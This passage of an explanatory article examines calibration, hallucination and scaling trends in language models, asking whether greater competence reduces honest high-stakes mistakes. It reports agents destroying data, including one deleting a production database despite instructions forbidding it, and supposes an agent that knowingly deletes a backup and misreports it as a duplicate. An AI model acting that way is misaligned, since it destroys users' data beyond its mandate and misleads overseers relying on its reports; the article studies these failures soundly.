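# Calibration, Hallucination and Inverse Scaling in Language Models: What the Trends Say About Honest High-Stakes Mistakes

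## Honest mistakes and the claim that competence will reduce them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model connected to tools for running commands, editing files or making purchases is called an agent. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Inverse scaling is performance that gets worse as models grow or reason for longer. All three bear on a common argument in AI safety research that a system with good aims will make fewer mistakes as it becomes more competent, so its mistakes need less attention than the risks from systems with bad aims.

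### An agent deletes a backup

Suppose a small company asks an agent to free space on a server whose disk is nearly full. The agent lists the largest folders and finds two with almost the same name, both apparently backups of the customer records. It concludes that the older one is a duplicate, deletes it, and reports the space freed. But the newer folder came from a backup job that had stopped partway, so the older one was the only complete backup. Three weeks later the main disk fails, and the company has no complete backup to restore from.

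This is an honest mistake, an error by a system that is trying to do what its user asked and is not trying to mislead anyone. It would be a deliberate failure if the agent had worked out that the older folder was the only backup, deleted it anyway because its training rewarded freeing disk space, and written in its summary that it had removed a duplicate. The command, the damage and the summary are the same in both versions. Only the agent's knowledge and goal differ, so you could not tell from the server's log alone which had happened. A case can also be mixed. If an agent honestly took the folder for a duplicate but claimed to have compared the contents when it had not, the deletion would be a mistake but the report would be deceptive.

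A high-stakes mistake is one whose harm is large and hard to reverse. That depends on what was in the folder and what other copies exist, not on how badly the agent reasoned. If the folder had held thumbnail images that another program rebuilds overnight, the same error of reasoning would have caused only a slow morning.

Real incidents resemble the invented one. In April 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the code editor Cursor misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. The entry's summary, which an AI system wrote, does not specify what the agent misread. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* gives more detail about another incident,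 in which a developer had told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed the junctions into the live files and deleted 48,218 of those files, along with the stored history that might have restored them. The developer had no remote backup. The agent then told him that it had broken something, which fits an honest mistake better than a deliberate one.

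### Three points at which the mistake could have been stopped

The agent could have reached the right belief. If it had compared the contents of the two folders, not just their names, it would have seen that the newer one was incomplete. Accuracy depends on both what the agent can work out and what it can see. If the only sign that the newer backup had failed had been a remark between two employees in a corridor, the agent could not have discovered the failure by reading the disk, however skilled it was.

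Failing that, the agent could have recognised that it might be wrong. This depends on both calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have one without the other. Suppose the agent deletes 100 folders in a month, is 98% confident about each, and is wrong about two. It is perfectly calibrated, since 98% of its judgements at that confidence were right. But it was equally confident about every folder, so it couldn't tell which two to worry about. For that it needs discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. For example, it might be 99.9% confident about the browser cache and 70% confident about the folder with "backup" in its name.

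Finally, the agent could have acted on its doubt. It could have asked the user, opened a few files to check, or moved the folder to another disk in place of deleting it. Declining to answer or act, or asking for help, because confidence is too low goes by the name of abstention. How low is too low depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the agent's confidence that the folder is redundant, *L* the loss if it is not, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worth it when

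(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

If *p* is 98%, the possible loss *L* is $50,000 and an interruption costs $5, the expected loss from going ahead is $1,000, so the agent should ask. For a cache that costs a dollar to rebuild, the expected loss is only two cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking. The agent needs a sound estimate of *L* as well as of *p*. Even if its doubts about whether a folder is redundant are well calibrated, it will still delete the folder if it badly underestimates the folder's value.

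A model can correctly identify a danger and still cause the harm moments later. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, asked Claude for a script to clean up after his other agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete his home directory, and the test correctly marked that directory as dangerous. The test's cleanup step then reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data from other records, so the harm was large but mostly reversible.

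### How developers train language models, and what "scale" means

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer shows the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each next fragment. The model learns many facts this way, because having learned some chemistry helps it predict the end of a sentence about chemistry. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

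Post-training covers everything after pretraining, and it uses three methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses. In learning from human preferences, people compare two responses and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning on graded tasks, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two methods as the usual way to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. It also cites evidence that post-training has a fairly shallow effect compared with pretraining, though much of that evidence comes from work on refusals and may not carry over to other behaviour.

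Developers post-train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning on graded problems, to write out extensive working before they answer. The length of that working can vary by question, and users can often set a limit on it.

"Scale" can mean the size of models within one family, which are trained on much the same data by much the same recipe and differ mainly in their number of parameters. It can also mean the succession of model generations, or the amount of reasoning a model does per question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined model size and reasoning length separately. It measured error incoherence, the fraction of a model's error that varies randomly between repeated attempts rather than recurring every time. Incoherence rose with reasoning length in every task and model tested. With larger models, it fell on easy tasks and stayed level or rose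 on hard ones. In these results, the claim that incoherence "increases with scale" is therefore true for reasoning length but not for model size in general.

Comparisons between generations are the hardest to interpret. A new release may be larger than the last, but it has usually also had newer pretraining data, more and different post-training, and perhaps reasoning training that its predecessor lacked. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish their sizes. If the newer model hallucinates less, the cause might be that a bigger model can hold more knowledge, or that post-training taught it to say "I don't know". Gains from size should continue as long as developers keep building bigger models, but gains from post-training could be lost if developers stop training for them or change their recipe. A buyer can compare generations to see which product is better, but isolating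 the effect of size takes a family of models that differ in little else.

### The claim that competence will reduce mistakes

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), did much to popularize the distinction between bad aims and poor execution. It calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, when the system "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compared such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best, and said explicitly that it can still make mistakes. An aligned AI may misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about what H wants at a given moment. It may know too little about the world to foresee a bad side effect, or too little about H's preferences to see that the side effect is bad. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

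None of these errors makes the assistant misaligned on Christiano's definition, which concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes apples, when H prefers oranges, is still aligned. Greater knowledge or ability would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. If it knew everything about H, for example, it would be less likely to mistake what H wants. Christiano also says that an aligned system deciding whether to ask H a question would weigh how important the choice is to H, how confident it is in its own guess and how annoying the question would be. These are the same three quantities as in the inequality above. The system can still misjudge when an interruption is welcome and so fail to ask questions it should have asked.

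Christiano wrote that a broader definition of alignment would take in many subproblems that he thought "much less urgent" and likely to need quite different techniques. In the discussion that followed he regretted this, writing that a definition was a bad way to rank research and that it was not obvious to him that alignment outranked the other problems. He kept the distinction, and by December 2021, when Daniel Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2021), he was calling the property "intent alignment". The claim rests on the distinction in the 2018 post, but the post does not predict that mistakes will become rare, and one item on its list, accidentally building an unaligned AI, could do as much harm as any deliberate failure.

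A Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues divides the ways AI could cause severe harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and uses this division to set research priorities. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, whereas in a mistake it does not know that its outputs will cause that harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues argue that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information, so a major component of reducing them "is simply to make AI systems more capable", which plenty of people are already working on. They also argue that because mistakes involve no adversary, testing and other ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on them as on human error, and existing defences against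 attackers should stop accidents too. They conclude that severe harm from mistakes is significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the paper's scope.

Besides greater capability, Shah and colleagues list three measures against mistakes: keeping AI out of extreme-stakes situations, passing its actions through a "shield" that verifies they are safe, and deploying in stages of rising stakes. They accept that mistakes do more damage as systems act more on the world, and that an agent may lack context a human would have, such as what medical staff tell each other but never enter in the record. They name two settings where a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. One is research in which an AI system develops a dangerous technology without realising what it is. The other is military use, where competition may push commanders to deploy a system despite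 the risks.

Two definitions in the DeepMind paper limit how far its argument reaches. "Severe" means harm to humanity on a significant scale and excludes anything that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash. The lost backup is a high-stakes mistake for the company but far from severe in this sense. The paper also defines what a system "knows" very broadly, to include any factor present in the model or its training process that could in principle predict the harmful output. This holds even if the model cannot put the factor into words and only a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, could find it. So if the agent's internal activity carried a detectable sign that the older folder was the only backup, and the agent deleted it anyway, the failure might count as misalignment even though the agent was trying to help. By Christiano's test it would still be a mistake.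 Some honest mistakes are therefore among the failures that the DeepMind paper treats as a priority.

With those limits, the claim is that errors of knowledge and skill shrink as ability grows, that ordinary engineering can handle most of what remains, and that safety work should therefore concentrate on systems with bad aims.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, argues that reliability has four parts, all independent of raw capability: how consistently a system behaves on repeated runs, how well it copes with small changes in its conditions, how well it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are. A highly capable system can therefore be unreliable, and a weaker one can be very reliable within its limits. The researchers based this division on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other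 industries where failure is dangerous. One of their motivating cases is Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and report that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose noticeably faster. Because this trend compares generations of models, it cannot separate the effect of size from that of training. Their overall reliability score deliberately excludes severity, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

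Hägele and colleagues take a position between the two. They found that larger models make fewer errors overall, as the claim would predict, but they doubt that greater size alone will remove incoherent errors. They suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they recommend more work on flaws in the goals that training sets, which is closer to the DeepMind paper's priorities than to a programme for preventing accidents.

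Part of the disagreement is over what "capability" includes. The Princeton group holds that an agent's grasp of its own limits should be measured separately from how many tasks it completes. Anyone who counts that grasp as a skill can accept all of the group's measurements and still say that a fully capable agent would have left the backup alone. The claim that competence will reduce honest mistakes can be tested only if capability means what developers usually report, which is success on tests of knowledge and skill. The question is then whether agents get better at doubting themselves when they should, and readier to act on those doubts, as their scores rise.

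## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Meteorologists had a formal score for checking the confidence of weather forecasts by 1950, and people who study language models still use it. Using it requires a number for the model's confidence in each answer and a judgement of whether that answer was right.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

No finite test can check calibration at every level of confidence, because few answers have exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

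ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.15 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points on average. ECE does not show the direction of the gap, but most studies of language models find overconfidence.

ECE has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how researchers group the answers. Dividing the confidence scale into ten equal intervals can give a different figure from putting equal numbers of answers in each group, even when the answers are the same. Second, a model can do well on ECE without being useful. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model could push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

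Discrimination needs a different measure, usually AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Only the order matters, so subtracting 20 points from every confidence figure would leave the AUROC unchanged.

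The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score only by stating its true chance of being right. Suppose the true chance is *q* and the model states *p*. Its expected score is

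*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on what the model states, so the expected score is lowest when *p* = *q*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24 and stating 95% gives 0.36. If the score used absolute differences instead of squares, stating 60% on the same answer would give an expected score of 0.48 and stating 100% would give 0.40, so training on it would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence.

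### Three models on 1,000 questions

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and gives a confidence of 60% every time. Model B gets 800 right and gives 95% every time. Model C also gets 600 right, but it gives 90% on 500 questions, of which it gets 450 right, and 30% on the other 500, of which it gets 150 right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
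| Right answers | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Answers above 85% confidence | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Errors among those answers | 0 | 200 | 50 |

A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but A gives every answer the same confidence, like the agent that was 98% confident about every folder, so its AUROC is 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. C gives 90% confidence to 450 of its 600 right answers and 30% confidence to 350 of its 400 wrong ones, so the right answer has higher confidence about 66% of the time. The two tie another 31% of the time, and adding half of that gives C an AUROC of 0.81.

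B has a better Brier score than A, despite being overconfident, because it gets more questions right. The Brier score is a calibration penalty plus a term for how mixed the outcomes are, minus a credit for separating answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. This is 0.0225 + 0.16 − 0 for B and 0 + 0.24 − 0.09 for C. A Brier score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model improved by learning more or by judging its own answers more accurately.

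If a user accepts only answers above 85% confidence, A supplies none, B supplies 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and C supplies 450 right and 50 wrong. A user who can tolerate errors might still prefer B. The choice depends on costs, so the rule from the backup example applies. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs $40, and that asking a person costs $5 and always prevents the error. At A's stated confidence, the expected loss from acting is $16 per question, so A asks every time, for a total of $5,000. At B's, the expected loss is only $2, so B never asks, and its 200 errors cost $8,000. C acts on its confident half and loses $2,000, then pays $2,500 to ask about the rest, for a total of $4,500.

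The most accurate model is the most expensive of the three. If B's confidence were corrected to 80%, its expected loss from answering would be $8 per question, so it would ask every time and cost $5,000, the same as A. That would save $3,000. To save more at the same accuracy, B would also need to assign lower confidence to the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### Three sources of a confidence figure

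Language models read and write in tokens, fragments of text up to about a word long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. A longer answer spans many tokens, so Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, multiplied the probabilities of all *n* tokens in the response and took the *n*th root, which gives a typical probability per token. The response included a short explanation before the answer, so this figure partly reflects how predictable the wording was.

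A model can also state a number when the prompt asks for one, or hedge with words such as "probably". Tao and colleagues converted hedges into numbers by having a second model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, rate how certain each response sounded from 0 to 1. They checked that this judge ranked phrases like "almost certain" above phrases like "unlikely", but acknowledge that the check was small and its reliability across subjects and model families is unclear.

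A finding about one of these three kinds of confidence may not apply to another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and a poorly calibrated stated number, or the reverse. Chatbot users see only the words and numbers in a reply, while developers can use token probabilities to build systems that filter out doubtful answers.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. This measures how much the model varies between attempts, and it takes far more computing than a single answer.

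### What researchers found before 2025

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four pretrained Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used the probability a model assigned to an answer letter as its confidence in that answer. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, bigger models were better calibrated, and a few worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

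They then had each model propose an answer and, in a new prompt, give the probability that it was true. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. But without worked examples, its ratings tended to cluster around 50% and were poorly calibrated. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, perhaps because a model rates its own mistakes as plausible.

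Most of this work used models without post-training. In a brief extra experiment, the team tested a model also trained on human preferences, and its calibration looked very poor. They then adjusted its temperature, a number *T* that divides the model's internal score for each option before the scores are converted into probabilities. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together without changing which option the model prefers. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a confidence of 95% into 76% and a confidence of 60% into 54%. This one setting largely fixed the model's calibration on three different tests. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

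*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) separates the effects of size and post-training more carefully. To study size, it uses Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Larger models were better calibrated, most clearly when they had to produce facts. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, every Pythia model did only slightly better than chance, yet the ECE still fell steadily with size. Since the larger models were hardly more accurate, the improvement must have come from their confidence, which fell into a lower and narrower range. This is good evidence that size can improve calibration independently of accuracy. This kind of improvement would also make a model more like Model A, because low confidence in every answer does not help identify the few that are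 right.

Zhu and colleagues studied post-training using one model, LLaMA-7B. Instruction tuning generally made its calibration worse, and longer tuning made it worse still. A set of synthetic examples did more harm than a set written by volunteers, which the researchers suggest is because the synthetic examples were more alike. Tuning did less harm when they left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small number of extra ones. Further training on preference data did not make calibration significantly worse, but they used the same lighter method and tested only one model, so this doesn't show that preference training is harmless in general.

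OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also compared calibration before and after post-training. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, cite it as evidence that learning from human preferences leaves token probabilities poorly calibrated, and they attribute this to the training objective. Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, which penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Rewarding preferred responses does not involve such a rule, so it does nothing to keep the model's probabilities accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, which favours confident guessing.

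### Eighty models on one benchmark

Tao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. A single prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and hedged wording where appropriate, so all three kinds of confidence came from the same response. The team discarded an average of 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence figure from them.

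The cleanest evidence on model size comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which share similar training. Users can also switch their reasoning mode on or off. The table gives results for confidence stated as a number, taken from Tao and colleagues' full published results.

| Qwen3 parameters | Accuracy, reasoning off | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, reasoning on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
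| 0.6 billion | 25% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 42% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 1.7 billion | 40% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 4 billion | 53% | 0.37 | 0.69 | 77% | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 billion | 59% | 0.32 | 0.71 | 84% | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 14 billion | 63% | 0.27 | 0.70 | 83% | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 32 billion | 70% | 0.23 | 0.69 | 84% | 0.10 | 0.73 |

ECE falls steeply with size, and Tao and colleagues conclude that larger models generally give more reliable estimates, with gains that level off. But accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.90 and 0.93 in every row with reasoning off. A model's average confidence cannot be higher than this sum, and it equals the sum if the model is overconfident at every level. Most likely, all six models had an average confidence of about 90%, and the larger ones were better calibrated because they answered more questions correctly. They show little sign of having learned to lower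 their confidence when they were likely to be wrong.

The AUROC column supports this reading. Discrimination improves from near chance at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.69 at 4 billion, then stops improving. The 32-billion-parameter model gets 17 more questions right in every hundred than the 4-billion one, but its stated confidence is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. For confidence expressed in words, AUROC fell with size, from 0.76 to 0.71. Tao and colleagues explain that the smallest models often ignored the instructions and gave muddled responses, which the judge rated as uncertain and many of which were wrong. The small models' high scores therefore don't show good self-knowledge.

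Tao and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models before and after post-training. Their full results are mixed, although they write that post-training improves all three kinds of confidence. It improved the ECE of stated numbers and worsened the ECE of token probabilities in all six models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.37 for stated numbers and rose from 0.32 to 0.42 for token probabilities. The calibration of hedged wording improved in four models and got worse in the two smallest. The worse token probabilities agree with the earlier findings. The improvement in stated numbers is new, and it may partly reflect models learning during post-training to follow a request for a confidence figure.

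Reasoning mode improved the ECE at every size. Accuracy also rose sharply in every pair, by 14 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model, although Tao and colleagues describe the ECE gain as an improvement that needs no increase in accuracy. In reasoning mode, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.91 and 0.97, so the models were probably no less confident than before. Reasoning did improve discrimination for every model except the smallest. The size of these gains is uncertain, because reasoning models often reached the length limit before giving an answer, and the team discarded those responses. If the questions that took the longest were also the hardest, discarding them would make reasoning look better than it is.

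Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's chat model and Grok 3 all scored between 77% and 79%, but the ECE of their stated numerical confidence ranged from 0.08 for Grok 3 to 0.18 for GPT-4.1. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had the highest accuracy of all 80 models, at 92%, and a low ECE of 0.08. But it came close to being a real Model B, because its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.58 and so barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Tao and colleagues credit the largest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode with excellent confidence estimates despite an accuracy of only 67%, but its accuracy is 88% in their full results, so it does not support their point.

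How well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy also depends on the subject. When Tao and colleagues measured confidence through hedged wording, average AUROC was more than 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. A model's confidence is therefore less useful in some fields where a user may have no quick way to check the answer.

### More reasoning per question

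Mei and colleagues at Princeton University tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini. They asked the models to state their confidence in their answers to five sets of questions. The models were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge, which has science questions from 2018, and on five subjects from MMLU, where they got more than 90% right. They were much worse calibrated on StrategyQA, whose questions take several unstated steps to answer, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They were also poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, which includes only short factual questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once, and all four models got less than 40% of these right.

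Mei and colleagues explain the pattern by accuracy. A model that is nearly always 95% confident looks well calibrated on a test where it gets 95% right and badly calibrated on one where it gets 40% right. Across the five sets, Gemini's accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −1, so its ECE fell linearly as its accuracy rose. The correlations for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 were close to that, while the correlation for Claude, the best calibrated overall, was −0.69. Kadavath and colleagues had found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks. Their pretrained models lowered their confidence on hard tasks, as measured by the probabilities of the answer letters, while Mei and colleagues' reasoning models mostly did not lower their stated confidence. The two studies measured confidence differently, so the comparison can't show that reasoning training caused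 the difference.

The researchers also ran o3-mini and Claude with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, but the benefit depended on whether reasoning helped to find the answer. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and the ECE rose by much more. Reasoning can help a model work through a physics problem, but it can't tell the model who won a particular award in 2010 if the model never learned the name.

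To isolate the effect on mistakes, the team looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions was always zero, so any change in ECE came from the model's confidence. From low to high reasoning, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude, so both models became more confident in wrong answers. This is a particular danger with agents, because a developer might reasonably give an agent more time to think before a risky step and then treat its higher confidence as reassurance.

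Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence figure. When the prompt told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident. A neutral prompt that only asked the copy to think about the reasoning was less effective and could increase overconfidence.

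Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite their 2026 study with Manuel Mager, which found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The answer is equally likely to be right either way, so at least one of the two confidence figures must be wrong. An agent that checks its own plan within a single conversation is in the situation that produces the higher confidence.

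### What developers publish about newer models

The models in these comparisons are several generations old, and developers have published little that would show whether the trend has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each report gives results on dozens of ability and safety tests, but none includes calibration. The researchers describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. They note that OpenAI reported calibration for GPT-4 but not for its later releases.

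Their paper argues that this is a matter of habit, because most benchmarks in those reports already have clear right answers and a model can state its confidence in its answer to each question. They want every benchmark result reported with a calibration score and reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. Longer free-form writing is harder to score, since an essay can be right in some places and wrong in others, so no single confidence figure applies to it. For now, anyone who claims that the newest models are better calibrated than those of early 2025 has to rely on outside tests or assume that calibration has improved along with accuracy.

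### Training a model to give calibrated confidence

Since ordinary post-training does not reward accurate confidence, several teams have tried to reward it directly. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) did so with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They had the model answer each training question several times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The more they differed, the less sure the model probably was. The resulting score had no natural scale, so the team used a separate set of questions with known answers to convert each score into a probability of being wrong. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reasoning about its own uncertainty and stating a figure close to that probability.

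The reward is based on the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target. This would encourage exaggeration if the target were either right or wrong, but here it is a probability, so the model does best by matching it. The team fixed the answers before this training began and trained only the confidence that followed, so any gain in calibration came without a change in the answers.

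On held-out trivia questions of the same kind as the training data, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.07 and the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model had not seen in this training, the ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.67. So the model learned how often it was right at mathematics much better than it learned which of its solutions were right, though the latter is more useful to an agent deciding when to ask for help.

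The team also trained the same model with a reward based on the Brier score, using only whether each answer was right or wrong. On trivia, this lowered the ECE to 0.16 and gave a slightly better AUROC than their own method. On mathematics, the ECE was 0.33, no better than before training, although the AUROC improved about as much as with their own method. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate confidence on the questions it scores, but it doesn't guarantee accurate confidence on other kinds of questions. Their own method's success on mathematics is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one new set of questions.

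Kadavath and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in an earlier experiment. They trained their 52-billion-parameter model to predict, before answering a question, whether it would know the answer. After training on trivia alone, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia and 0.61 on a task of completing the last word of a passage. The Brier score on that task was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 a model would get from stating 50% every time. When they added word completion and two other tasks to the training, the AUROC on word completion rose to 0.85 and the Brier score fell to 0.11. On GSM8K, which was in neither round of training, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75. Training on more varied questions therefore improved the model's predictions on an unfamiliar task, but its AUROC there was still below the 0.85 it reached on word completion after training on it.

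### Lost knowledge or distorted expression

Post-training could make a model's confidence less reliable in two ways. It could destroy the information that separates likely answers from unlikely ones, or it could preserve that information but distort the confidence figures. A developer who knows the shape of the distortion can correct the figures easily, but recovering lost information would take more training.

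Several results suggest that post-training distorts a model's confidence rather than destroying the information behind it. In 2022, a single temperature setting largely fixed the calibration of Anthropic's preference-trained model, and adjusting one number could not have restored lost knowledge. In the Qwen3 comparison, post-training worsened the ECE of token probabilities in all six pairs, but their AUROC improved in five and barely changed in the sixth. AUROC should have fallen if post-training had destroyed the information.

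Variation in a model's repeated answers can also show uncertainty that its stated confidence misses. Tao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B the same questions ten more times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. This measure had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.69 for stated confidence, and reduced the ECE from 0.23 to 0.08. The model's answers varied more on questions it was likely to get wrong, but its stated confidence did not reflect this. The gains that Jenane and colleagues achieved with fixed answers are consistent with this result.

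But Jin, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) that a temperature that works on one set of questions often fails on another, so no single setting is likely to suit a model that people use for many different tasks. They propose changing the model during training so that one temperature can work across more kinds of questions. Their argument weakens the case from 2022, which rested on one preference-trained model and three tests.

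The problem goes beyond how the model expresses its confidence. Suppose a model states 95% confidence both on chemistry questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and on contract law questions, where it is right 60% of the time. Any rule that converts 95% into a single new figure will be wrong for at least one subject. Correcting both requires knowing which subject a question belongs to and how reliable the model is in that subject. Within chemistry the stated confidence is only distorted, but across the two subjects it fails to discriminate between more and less reliable answers.

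The evidence therefore suggests that post-training mostly distorts confidence and leaves much of the underlying information intact, but that recovering that information takes either test questions from the field in question or many attempts at each answer. Developers can gather thousands of trivia questions with known answers, but nobody had labeled examples for the one company's folders that the agent had to decide about when it deleted the backup. Asking the agent ten times would have helped only if it had sometimes reached a different conclusion.

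## Why training leads models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. He was born in the autumn, so all three dates were hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements presented as fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses the word more widely, to include unsupported statements even if they happen to be true.

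A model can hallucinate without being miscalibrated, or be miscalibrated and seldom hallucinate. Model A in the previous section was perfectly calibrated but wrong four times in ten. If it stated its answers without its 60% confidence, all 400 of its errors would be hallucinations. A model that gets 99% of its answers right and claims to be 99.99% sure seldom hallucinates, but a user who relied on its confidence would expect one error in 10,000 answers and get 100.

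Kalai and his co-authors, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain hallucination in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that makes up answers when it lacks the facts. Post-training then fails to correct this, because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

### Recognising true statements and generating them

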